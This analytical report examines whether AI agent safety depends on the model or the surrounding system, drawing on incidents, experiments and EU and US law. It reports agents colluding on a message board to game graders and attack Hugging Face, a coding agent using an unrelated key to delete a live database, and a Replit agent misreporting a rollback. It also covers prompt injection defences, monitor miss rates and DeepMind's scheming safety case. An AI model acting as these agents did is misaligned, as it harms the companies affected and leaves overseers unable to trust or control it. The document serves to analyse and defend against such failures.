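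People also missed chances to intervene. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI has since introduced monitoring that reads agents' reasoning, and says this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

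After the incident, OpenAI devised a test of how readily a model attacks off-limits systems during ExploitGym tasks. In preliminary experiments, giving the model the scaffold and system prompt from OpenAI's released products could reduce this propensity to less than 1% of its baseline. This is the most striking figure in favor of the system view. If it holds up, the effect is much larger than most in the scaffold experiments described earlier.

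This result warrants caution for several reasons. OpenAI changed the scaffold and the prompt together, so nobody can tell which one made the difference. The product prompt encourages agents to stay within bounds, and it may account for most of the difference by drawing on what the model had already learned. The report calls the scaffold ChatGPT's in one place and Codex's in another, and it doesn't name the model tested. OpenAI stopped running the research model on 25 July, so the result may come from a different one.

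The figure is also relative, and OpenAI doesn't give the baseline. If the number of attackers had fallen in proportion, 1% of 700 would still be seven agents. With so few, the board might never have grown large enough for agents to organise an attack, and the figure would then understate the benefit. But a few agents might have been enough, since a single agent started the board and a single agent found the credentials that began the attack.

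### What the agents did together

The message board changed what the agents could achieve. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it can't learn how the grader treats that answer. Some agents arranged for information about their grading to reach the board after they had finished, which helped only the others. Some agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, occasionally after other agents had pressed them to. Wijk and colleagues judge that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached several of these milestones alone. The attack is a real example of the non-composition that people who study groups warn about.

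It is harder to tell how much the group changed what agents were willing to do. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack began to spread rapidly, over 90% joined it. Participation climbed quickly after one agent showed that the method worked and another posted a copy.

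That timing fits Vaid's second explanation at least as well as the first. The agents had just received a working method, and they already wanted what it seemed to offer. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasons of 100 attackers that joined in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 had shown interest in the grader and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' transcripts, while only 25 had responded to an assignment and 21 had mentioned helping their peers. The categories overlap, and the investigators had no time to check the labels carefully. Anderson adds that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat, so they may have been easy to persuade.

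This may also explain why so few objected. In DeepMind's experiment, nearly a quarter of the agents protested. In the OpenAI transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did. DeepMind's agents came across the fraud while looking for honest proofs, and they had a channel for complaints, even if nobody was reading it. Some of OpenAI's agents wrote that they saw no way to report anything. The models also differed, so we can't tell from this comparison which differences mattered.

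The group sometimes held agents back. One agent found that it could email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but first asked the board for consent. It dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be manipulating a real person. The restraint was narrow, since both agents continued to take part in an attack on a real company. Still, an agent that defers to its peers can adopt their moral objections as well as their methods.

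### What the investigators could not test

Wijk and colleagues couldn't resample the research model's runs, the way Anthropic resampled Mythos 5's, because OpenAI had restricted access to the model. With access, they could have rerun an agent from just before it joined the attack, with its peers' messages removed, to measure how much those messages influenced it. They could also have put Sol in the same position to see how much the agent's behavior depended on the model.

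The investigators' agreement with OpenAI also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The evidence about training therefore comes from OpenAI alone. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the investigators' report, and did so in places. The investigators say that, except where they noted it, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions.

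The volume of material also limited the investigation. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They relied on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues caught these agents making mistakes and adopting the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. They found no sign that Sol had lied to them, but they aren't confident they would have noticed.

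## Whether training or restricted permissions prevent more harm

A company whose agent has caused harm has to choose a fix, even if nobody can establish how much the model, the scaffold or other agents contributed. Choosing a unit of analysis partly means choosing where to look for that fix. People who analyse the model tend to look to training, while those who analyse the system favour permissions, automatic checks and human approval.

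### Authority that the task doesn't need

Security engineers have long followed the principle of least privilege, which is to give a person or program only the authority the job requires. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, applies it by describing an agent as

A = (M, T, E, P)

where M is the model, T its tools, E the environment in which the tools run, and P the authority available to the agent. Zhu and Cai's formula divides authority between the scaffold and the user, while this one gives it a letter of its own. Risk arises when P exceeds the minimum the task needs and the agent's tools turn the excess into actions.

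Agents often get excess authority by default, because a command run on a cloud machine inherits whatever passwords and network access the machine has. They can also get it indirectly. A sandboxed agent may be able to start an automated process that publishes software using credentials the agent lacks. A company that checks only the agent's own account will underestimate P.

Goel tested some simple restrictions on an agent running GPT-5.1, with ten runs of each situation before and after the restriction. The table gives percentages of runs.

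| Situation | Remedy | Unsafe before | Unsafe after | Task success before | Task success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has stronger tools than it needs | Allow fewer tools | 40 | 0 | 70 | 60 |
| Files contain hidden instructions | Filter the text | 90 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| The environment contains secrets | Remove the secrets | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Scripts leak secrets | Check scripts against a policy | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

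Three of the four remedies removed all the unsafe behaviour with little downside, but ten runs is a small sample. Goel assumes that agents are "benign but fallible", so the experiment is weak evidence about agents that look for ways round a restriction.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test version of the software. When its credentials didn't work, it found a digital key in an unrelated file and used it to delete some storage at Railway, the company's cloud provider. That storage held the live data. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups stored with the database. Railway later restored the data from other backups.

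PocketOS had created the key for routine work on web domains. According to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, its founder, Jer Crane, said the company would never have stored the key if it had known the key could also delete live data. The key therefore gave more access than the company realized.

Several changes could have helped:

| Change | Who could have made it | Effect on this incident |
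|---|---|---|
| A key that works only for domain settings | Railway or PocketOS | The delete command would have failed |
| A person's confirmation before any deletion | Railway | Crane's staff could have stopped it, if they had read the request carefully |
| Backups stored elsewhere and easy to restore | Railway or PocketOS | The deletion would have gone ahead but done less damage |
| Training to stop and ask when credentials fail | Anthropic | The agent would probably have asked for help |

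The narrower key is the most dependable of these, because it would have worked whatever the model did. But narrowing that key would have protected only the systems it could reach. An agent with the same tendency could do similar damage at another company that leaves a powerful key in a file.

Evidence suggests the tendency wasn't unique to PocketOS. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from Anthropic's internal incident log in which an agent met a login error and began searching for other credentials. Anthropic calls such conduct overeager, and documented the pattern in its published report on Opus 4.6, the model PocketOS was using. PocketOS had also put explicit safety rules in its project settings, but the agent broke them. Written instructions were therefore not enough in this case, and the loss could have been prevented either by training the model to follow such rules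 more reliably or by giving the agent a key with narrower permissions.

When Crane asked the agent what had happened, it wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. That explanation adds little, because a model can produce a plausible confession without any record of why it acted. In an earlier case, an agent made by the coding company Replit deleted a customer's live database and then wrongly told the customer that a rollback wouldn't work (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*).

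### The argument that training can't make actions safe

Li and Zhao argue in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (June 2026) that developers can't build agent safety into a model's weights. They reason that when a model writes instructions for a crime, the harm is in the text, so a model can learn from examples which texts to withhold. But when an agent deletes a record, the harm depends on whether the user authorised the deletion, which the text of the command doesn't show.

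Li and Zhao therefore define a safe action, a, by three conditions:

- competence, meaning that a does what the user intended
- restraint, meaning that auth(a) ⊆ A, or that the authority a uses lies within the authority A that the user granted
- resistance, meaning that a doesn't follow instructions from an attacker

Most tests record only whether a model refuses bad requests and accepts good ones. Such a test gives the same score to an agent that looks for a file in one folder and an agent that searches the whole account for it, so it can't detect a lack of restraint. This is a good criticism of the tests, whether or not training can teach restraint.

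They support their conclusion with three lines of evidence. One comes from models trained to reject prompt injection, an attempt to control a model through instructions planted in text it reads. In single-turn tests, adding one word associated with attacks raised wrongful refusals by up to 50%, and harmless reasoning near the end of a prompt led to rejection up to 90% of the time. The models seem to have learned what attacks look like without learning what makes them harmful.

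*The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) examines how defence training affects agents. After two kinds of this training, models failed at the first step of 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with about 3% before training. These failures happened before the agent had read any outside text. Llama-3 also refused fewer attacks after training, down from 83% to 37% or 27%, depending on the method.

The third line of evidence comes from leading models without any such training. The strongest chose wrongly in more than a third of requests that required it to pick a suitable skill, and models used only the authority they needed throughout in fewer than 15% of requests. A likely reason is that narrow tools require details, such as a folder name, that broad tools don't need. Models declined to choose in fewer than 1.5% of cases.

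This evidence shows that some training makes agents worse, but it doesn't show that training can't work. *The Autonomy Tax* tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and the results varied greatly with the method:

| Base model | Defence training | Tasks completed before | Tasks completed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | StruQ | 86.6% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3 | SecAlign | 86.6% | 63.9% |
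| Llama-3.1 | Meta SecAlign | 86.6%* | 85.6% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 50.5% | 14.4% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 50.5% | 1.0% |

*Measured on Llama-3, the closest available comparison.

Meta's version lowered task completion by only about one percentage point, so a large loss of usefulness isn't inevitable. But it refused 68% of attacks, compared with 80% for its base model, which supports Li and Zhao. Their claim that training raised timeouts from 13% to 99% is misleading, because the two figures come from different base models. SecAlign raised timeouts from 13% to 36% on Llama-3 and from 50% to 99% on Mistral. All three lines of evidence come from studies led by the same researcher, so independent replication would help.

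The theoretical argument also has a gap. A model can't work out what a user authorised if nothing in its input bears on the question, but a scaffold can put that information in the prompt, as Codex does with its message about permissions. When the information is missing, a model can still learn to notice that and ask. The finding that models almost never decline to choose suggests that developers haven't taught them to do this well, but it doesn't show that models can't learn it.

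Li and Zhao want a separate mechanism to compare each action with what the user has authorized. That mechanism also needs this authorization to be specified, and they list specifying it for open-ended tasks as an unsolved problem. If a user says only "handle my travel", moving the check outside the model doesn't determine how much the agent may spend.

### Instructions hidden in web pages and files

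Prompt injection is a useful case for comparing the two remedies because developers have tried both. They can train a model to ignore instructions from outsiders, or build the scaffold so that those instructions have less influence on what the agent is allowed to do.

In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, an outside firm commissioned by Anthropic, tested agents on 72 attack scenarios, ten times each. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as financial fraud. Anthropic published the results, given here as the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

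| Agent | No added safeguards | With automatic checks |
|---|---|---|
| Newest Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03 | 5.83 |

The Claude figures cover Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. If each model faced all 720 attempts, a 0.09% success rate is about two successes in 2,160 attempts. Automatic checks stopped more than two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, but attacks still succeeded less often against Claude without checks than against GPT-5.6 Sol with them. This suggests that a model's weights can contribute substantially to safe action.

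This comparison isn't a clean test of training, however, because the models differ in many ways besides their training against prompt injection, and they ran in different scaffolds. The attacks had also been optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, which none of these agents used, so an attacker who worked directly on one of the tested models might succeed more often. Experiments such as Anthropic's, in which extra training exercises with impossible tasks reduced biased reasoning in a model from the Mythos 5 training run, give cleaner evidence that training changes an agent's conduct.

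Separating trusted from untrusted text can help protect a safety check from planted instructions. In Claude Code, a second model reviews the agent's riskier actions before they run. This checker sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the web pages, files or other results the agent has read. An instruction planted in that material may mislead the agent, but the checker never reads it directly. The checker also doesn't see the agent's reasoning, so that reasoning can't persuade it to approve an action.

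The separation is only partial, because the agent still reads the untrusted text. A stricter design would keep that text away from the part of the agent that chooses its actions. This would be safer but would make some jobs hard or impossible. For example, an agent fixing a bug from a written report has to let the report influence what it does.

In Anthropic's early 2026 tests, the checker missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real overeager actions. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, but this reduces usefulness only slightly because a blocked agent can usually find another way to do the job. The checker's miss rates can't be compared directly with the 0.09%, because that figure is the share of whole attacks that succeeded, while the miss rates apply once an agent is already attempting something harmful. An attack also has to get past both layers, although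 both are language models and may make the same errors.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified an action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up some work may not have agreed to let it erase the history of that work. Li and Zhao say a model lacks information about what the user has agreed to, and the separate checker lacked it too.

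Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked a later version of the checker, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the checker more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. This reduced the share of attacks the checker missed from 12% to 7% and did not require retraining the agent's model.

Goel's results suggest that limiting the damage an attack can do can work better than trying to recognise the attack. Filtering hidden instructions still left half the runs unsafe, and retries around the filtered text added about 54 minutes to the recorded running time. In a different scenario, removing secrets from the environment added 23 seconds and eliminated the leaks, because the agent couldn't leak secrets it couldn't reach, even if it followed an attacker's instructions.

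### Asking a person first

Human approval is appealing because users know better than the model or a checker what they meant to authorise, but in practice they rarely use that knowledge. Anthropic reported early in 2026 that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and by August they accepted 97%. Most requests are harmless, so a high rate is reasonable, but users could also reach it by approving requests without reading them.

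Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous commands by giving 1,053 paid professional testers sessions in which one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. People may take more care with their own code than with a test project, so the testers' rates may understate how often people catch dangerous commands in their own work.

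The checker blocked 937 of the commands, and the testers stopped only six that it had let through. Requiring both approvals would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, barely more than the checker blocked alone. The testers' extra knowledge added almost nothing when they had to apply it to a long stream of routine requests.

Experienced users of Claude Code let the agent run without any approvals about twice as often as new users do. Anthropic interprets this as trust growing gradually, but acknowledges that part of the difference may come from users changing a default they never liked (study reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026). Part of it may also arise because people who dislike agents stop using them before they become experienced.

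Human approval works better when a company uses it sparingly. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. Plans are easier to judge because they describe the purpose of the work, and users see far fewer of them. Many of those rejections probably concern quality more than safety, but they show that people read the plans. A company could let an automatic check handle routine commands and ask a person only about the plan and the few irreversible actions.

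### What a restriction can't do

Permissions and checks are good at stopping an agent from doing something, but they help less when the harm comes from something the agent fails to do. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) observes that models built to monitor agents mostly check for forbidden actions. An agent that finds a customer's data exposed and tells nobody could pass every such check. A company can require some duties in the scaffold, such as a report at the end of each job, but it has to think of them in advance.

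*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) identifies further difficulties for outside checks. An action may have effects that nobody can reverse, and the check may depend on a wrong judgement. A mathematical guarantee that an agent never breaks a rule is therefore only as reliable as the method for deciding whether an action breaks it. "Never send more than £500" is easy to check, but "never send confidential information" requires someone or something to recognise what is confidential.

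Irreversible actions are a larger problem for robots. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) points out that no sandbox can contain a physical action. Its design, Thea, uses fixed safety checks that the model can't skip, such as measuring the distance to obstacles before the robot moves. Restrictions are still possible, but they have to work before the robot acts, because there may be no backup to restore afterwards.

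### Reach and fit

The strongest practical argument for training is its reach, described earlier. Permissions protect only the deployments where someone has set them, while a more careful model also protects companies that have never thought about permissions.

People often set permissions badly. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let it run some shell commands without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Broad rules are understandable. A sandbox is safe, but according to Anthropic it takes a lot of maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that needs network access breaks the isolation. Users also want agents that can deal with unexpected problems, and an agent can't do that if its permissions cover only the problems its user foresaw.

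A simple calculation shows how reach can compensate for a weaker effect. Suppose that better training prevents half of all accidental deletions in every deployment, while careful permissions prevent nine in ten, but only at the companies that set them. If all companies start with the same risk, permissions prevent more deletions overall only when the share of companies that set them is above

0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 56%

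These numbers are illustrative. The threshold would be higher if the companies that neglect permissions also have the most accidents, which seems likely.

A company that supplies a scaffold or a cloud service can protect thousands of deployments without changing a model, so training doesn't always have the greater reach. After the deletion in July 2025, Replit began automatically separating its users' development databases from their live ones. In August 2026, Anthropic made its automatic checker the default for many Claude Code users, and the checker sets aside users' broadest permission rules while it runs. OpenAI found in preliminary results that the scaffold and prompt from its products greatly reduced attacks on off-limits systems, and it can distribute that software widely.

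The main advantage of permissions is that the deploying company can fit them to its own systems. The company can find out things that the model's developer can't, such as that its test storage also holds its live data, and can set limits on the agent that still apply when the model's judgement fails. When the agent never needs to take an action, removing its ability to do so is usually better than training the model not to, since it prevents the harm without interfering with the agent's work.

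Many harmful actions are sometimes necessary for the agent's work. A coding agent has to delete files, and Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that one running in Claude Code deleted 48,000 of them in under two minutes. Forbidding deletion would make the agent less useful, but a company that permits it needs a way to distinguish the right deletions from the wrong ones. A fixed limit on how many files the agent may delete at once would catch the largest mistakes. For the rest, the company depends on the judgement of the agent's model or of a checker, and when the checker is also a language model, its training matters too.

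## What laws and safety assessments take as their unit

A legal duty has to fall on someone, so lawmakers have to choose a unit of analysis. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses both the model and the system, while three US states have mostly used the developer of a very large model.

### Models and systems in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It defines an AI system more broadly, as one that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, agents fall under the rules for both models and systems rather than forming a separate category, because an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is also a system. The Commission calls its views on agents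 "only preliminary".

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must document it and tell firms that build on it what it can and can't do. If the model has "systemic risk", the provider must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

The duties for a system depend mostly on what people use it for. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, point out that an agent built on another firm's model creates two regulated objects, often with different companies responsible for each. The deletion at PocketOS, where Cursor was running on Claude Opus 4.6, shows how the Act would divide the roles if it applied:

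| Role in the Act | Who held it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Anthropic | Those described above |
| System provider | The company behind Cursor | Transparency; for high-risk systems, also risk management, logging and a design that people can oversee |
| Deployer | PocketOS | Few, unless the system is high-risk; then human oversight, monitoring and keeping logs |

A company that builds an agent on its own model holds the first two roles. The law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that a company that adapts someone else's model can also become a model provider, but only if the change is large enough. Under the Commission's guideline, that means using more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Writing prompts, connecting tools and adding memory involve no training, so a firm can greatly change an agent's behaviour without taking on any duties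 for the model.

Under the Act, an agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk but a coding agent normally isn't, so a coding agent that can erase a company's live database may be subject to fewer duties. Railway, the cloud provider, supplied neither the model nor the agent, so these duties don't apply to it. Other EU laws, such as those on cybersecurity, may fill part of that gap.

The timetable also favours the model as a unit. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2026, but the requirements for high-risk systems start in December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others.

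### Where agents strain the two categories

The Act separates models from systems, but its rules for models already require some analysis of systems. A model's autonomy and use of tools can determine whether the Commission designates it as having systemic risk, and the provider of a designated model must consider how agents will use it.

It is also hard to say where one system ends. The law firm Slaughter and May describes two absurd extremes: either every connected device belongs to a single system, or every function in a program is a separate system. The Act must mean something in between, but the Commission's guidelines don't address the question. For a team of agents with different owners, the answer could determine whether anyone is responsible for how the agents behave together. Hacker and Holweg, in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, want oversight to shift towards the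 orchestration layer, the software that coordinates agents and their tasks, because interactions between agents create new risks there.

Under the Act, a provider must assess a system before selling it and reassess it after a "substantial modification". But an agent with memory may change its conduct by rewriting its own notes, without anyone deciding to modify it. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace can't currently meet the Act's requirements. They advise providers to begin with an inventory of things that are mostly outside the model: the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects.

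### The planned investigations and the research exemption

In 2026, agents broke out of tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, and the incidents have become the first serious trial of these rules. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the Commission's AI Office. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as Constantin (2026) recounts in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the office's requests to leading developers covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. One question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The legal duty falls on the model's provider, but answering that question requires examining the system around the model.

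On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission has said publicly only that it is assessing the companies' replies. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its yearly sales.

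Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies to the incidents, which happened during tests. Article 2(8), which Apollo Research quotes in an analysis of internal deployment, exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model or system before it is placed on the market or put into service. The case for exemption is strongest for a model that its developer had never released, such as the internal research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

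The Commission says a provider's duties under the EU AI Act run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher quoted in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), thinks the question of when they apply is harder than that, because the Act is product legislation built around the moment of sale. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) finds four readings of the Act that would bring internally deployed models within its scope, along with several objections.

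Two details of the law help the Commission. The exemption for purely internal use of a general-purpose model doesn't apply if the model affects individuals' rights, as the law firm Weil notes, and a break-in could well do that. The exemption in Article 2(8) also doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions". But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, which doesn't fit an accidental escape well. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could instead count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. That argument seems more promising because it concerns what the company did before the agents got out.

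If the exemption does cover these tests, the Act has a gap where agents most need attention. When a chatbot produces harmful text in a test, its testers may be the only people who read it, but an agent can harm strangers during testing, before there is any product to regulate.

The available penalties have a related weakness. The AI Office can restrict or recall a model, but Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a provider could say it had shut that model down and switched to another. Switching models wouldn't have been enough at OpenAI, where agents on a second model retook the same server. Pandit suggests that regulators could also restrict internet access until the provider fixes the problem.

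### Three US state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That is ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. SB 53 applies to a developer once it has started to train such a model, whether or not it ever sells it, so the law avoids the European dispute about market placement. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

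New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same revenue figure. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). In all three states, the unit is a developer that the law identifies by its model and size, regardless of the permissions an agent holds.

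California's reporting duty does reach conduct in a deployment, but only if the conduct is extreme. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
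- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The deletion at PocketOS fits none of these. The attack on Hugging Face might fit the last one, because the agents looked for ways to deceive a grader. The test was meant to elicit hacking, which a lawyer could argue is different from eliciting deception. OpenAI could reply that the attack didn't show a higher risk of catastrophe.

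The duty to report also falls only on the developer. A company that deploys an agent on someone else's model may see the harm first but does not have to tell the state, although California gives the public a way to report incidents. If the deployer says nothing, the developer may never learn of the incident.

Europe has had similar trouble with reporting. OpenAI told the AI Office about the July attack. But the Commission has acknowledged that the company failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a software repository. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

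### A safety case with an undefined system

Developers also assess safety themselves. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing misaligned goals). Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined this safety case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

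DeepMind's argument has a simple form. To cause severe harm (H), a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans (S) and situational awareness (A), meaning knowledge of its own circumstances. Tests indicated that it lacked at least one of them:

H → (S and A)

not S, or not A

therefore, not H

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The argument also has a practical advantage, because DeepMind doesn't have to show that the model's goals are good. If a model couldn't do the harm in any scaffold, the choice of scaffold wouldn't matter.

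Barrett and colleagues challenge both premises. They dispute the need for stealth by citing the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024, which disrupted 8.5 million Windows systems without anyone hiding anything. One bad change had reached a privileged channel, and ordinary checks had missed it. This is a good objection to the claim, in the diagram of DeepMind's argument, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". It is weaker against the text, where the claim is mostly limited to scheming. Their other example, a 2012 trading error that cost Knight Capital more than $460 million, falls short of the $1 billion they use to define severe financial harm.

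Their objection to the second premise is about the unit of analysis. DeepMind hadn't specified whether "AI model" meant the weights alone or also the scaffold, memory and tools. The reviewers therefore drew up their own model of the deployed system, with 11 components:

| Layer | Components |
|---|---|
| Human governance | The person who sets the task; the reviewer who can approve or block work |
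| Orchestration | Scaffold; assembly of prompts and context; memory |
| Inference | The language model |
| Control and execution | Access rules; tool gateway; safety monitors; logging; escalation and incident response |

The reviewers think DeepMind's evaluations tested only the language model, though an agent's other components can supply some of what the model lacks. Prompts and stored notes can tell it where it is running and who is watching. A scaffold that links many steps can let it do harm through actions that each look innocent, which would require less stealth from the model itself. The model is one of 11 components, but it doesn't necessarily account for one eleventh of the risk. The reviewers also didn't build such a system to see whether Gemini's abilities rose, so they show that the test results may not apply to a deployed system, but not how far off they could be.

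Barrett and colleagues also found that DeepMind hadn't made clear whether "internal deployment" in its safety case meant use within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. DeepMind didn't specify how people would oversee the model, and it didn't prove that the model hadn't deliberately underperformed in the tests. Barrett and colleagues judged the test results to be moderate evidence that the model lacked the particular behaviours tested, but only weak evidence that it lacked the abilities that would matter in deployment.

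The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and set out to argue that the system was unsafe. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case in a deployment decision or meant it as research, which would need less rigour. They praised DeepMind for publishing an argument clear enough to criticise.

### What evaluators agree to report

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of leading developers. It acknowledges that the results of an evaluation "may depend substantially on the system configuration and evaluation setup". It calls for evaluation reports to document the system version, the environment, the task, the methods used to elicit behaviour, the success criteria and the assumptions that connect the test to a real risk. Gringras's finding that a scaffold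 can silently drop a question's answer options shows why such details matter.

The document includes models in its scope and calls for better measurement of their capabilities and propensities, but it adds that risk also depends on whether a company acts on what it finds. Audits of whole organisations are still uncommon. It describes responsibility for agents as spread across developers, deployers, cloud providers and open-source projects. Because it is a research agenda, it doesn't settle how a court should divide that responsibility.

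Safety tests are least developed for groups of agents. The Consensus lists adversarial testing of several agents together as a priority and describes practices for multi-agent systems as still being researched. Barrett and colleagues note that DeepMind has recognised risks from multi-agent interactions in other work, but that its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy it uses to decide when a model needs extra safeguards, doesn't cover them.

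System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, have no standard place for multi-agent testing either. Despite their name, they mainly cover one model at a time. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 described conversations between two copies of the model, but in a section on the model's possible welfare. Anthropic has since studied groups of agents in much more detail, including their collusion and sabotage. But customers can't learn from one developer's experiments, mostly on its own models, how an agent will behave among agents from other companies.

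### Few developers, many deployers

There is a strong practical case for regulating the model. Few companies can train the largest models. The Commission sent its first requests for information to just over 30 providers, whereas far too many companies deploy agents for a regulator to question each one. A computing threshold is also easy to check, and a developer can estimate before training whether a model will cross it. "Sufficiently autonomous" would be much harder to define. A single developer can also retrain a model or withdraw it from everyone it serves, unless it has already released the weights.

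Deployers, however, grant an agent's permissions and know the setting it works in. A computing threshold doesn't measure permissions or setting, so a model falls on the same side of it whether it answers trivia or manages a hospital's records. A small model falls below the threshold even if somebody has given it an administrator's password.

These considerations support giving developers and deployers different duties. A regulator can reasonably require a developer to measure its model's tendencies, contain its own tests and warn its customers. It makes less sense to hold the developer responsible for every password a customer leaves in a file. The deployer can more easily limit what the agent can access, but needs the developer's knowledge of the model to do so.

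The EU AI Act already requires model providers to pass some of that knowledge to the firms that build on their models, but it requires those firms to report much less back. The deployer of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the system's provider, which may not be the company that trained the model. The deployer of an ordinary coding agent has no such duty, so if the agent deletes a database, the model's developer may first learn of it from the news.
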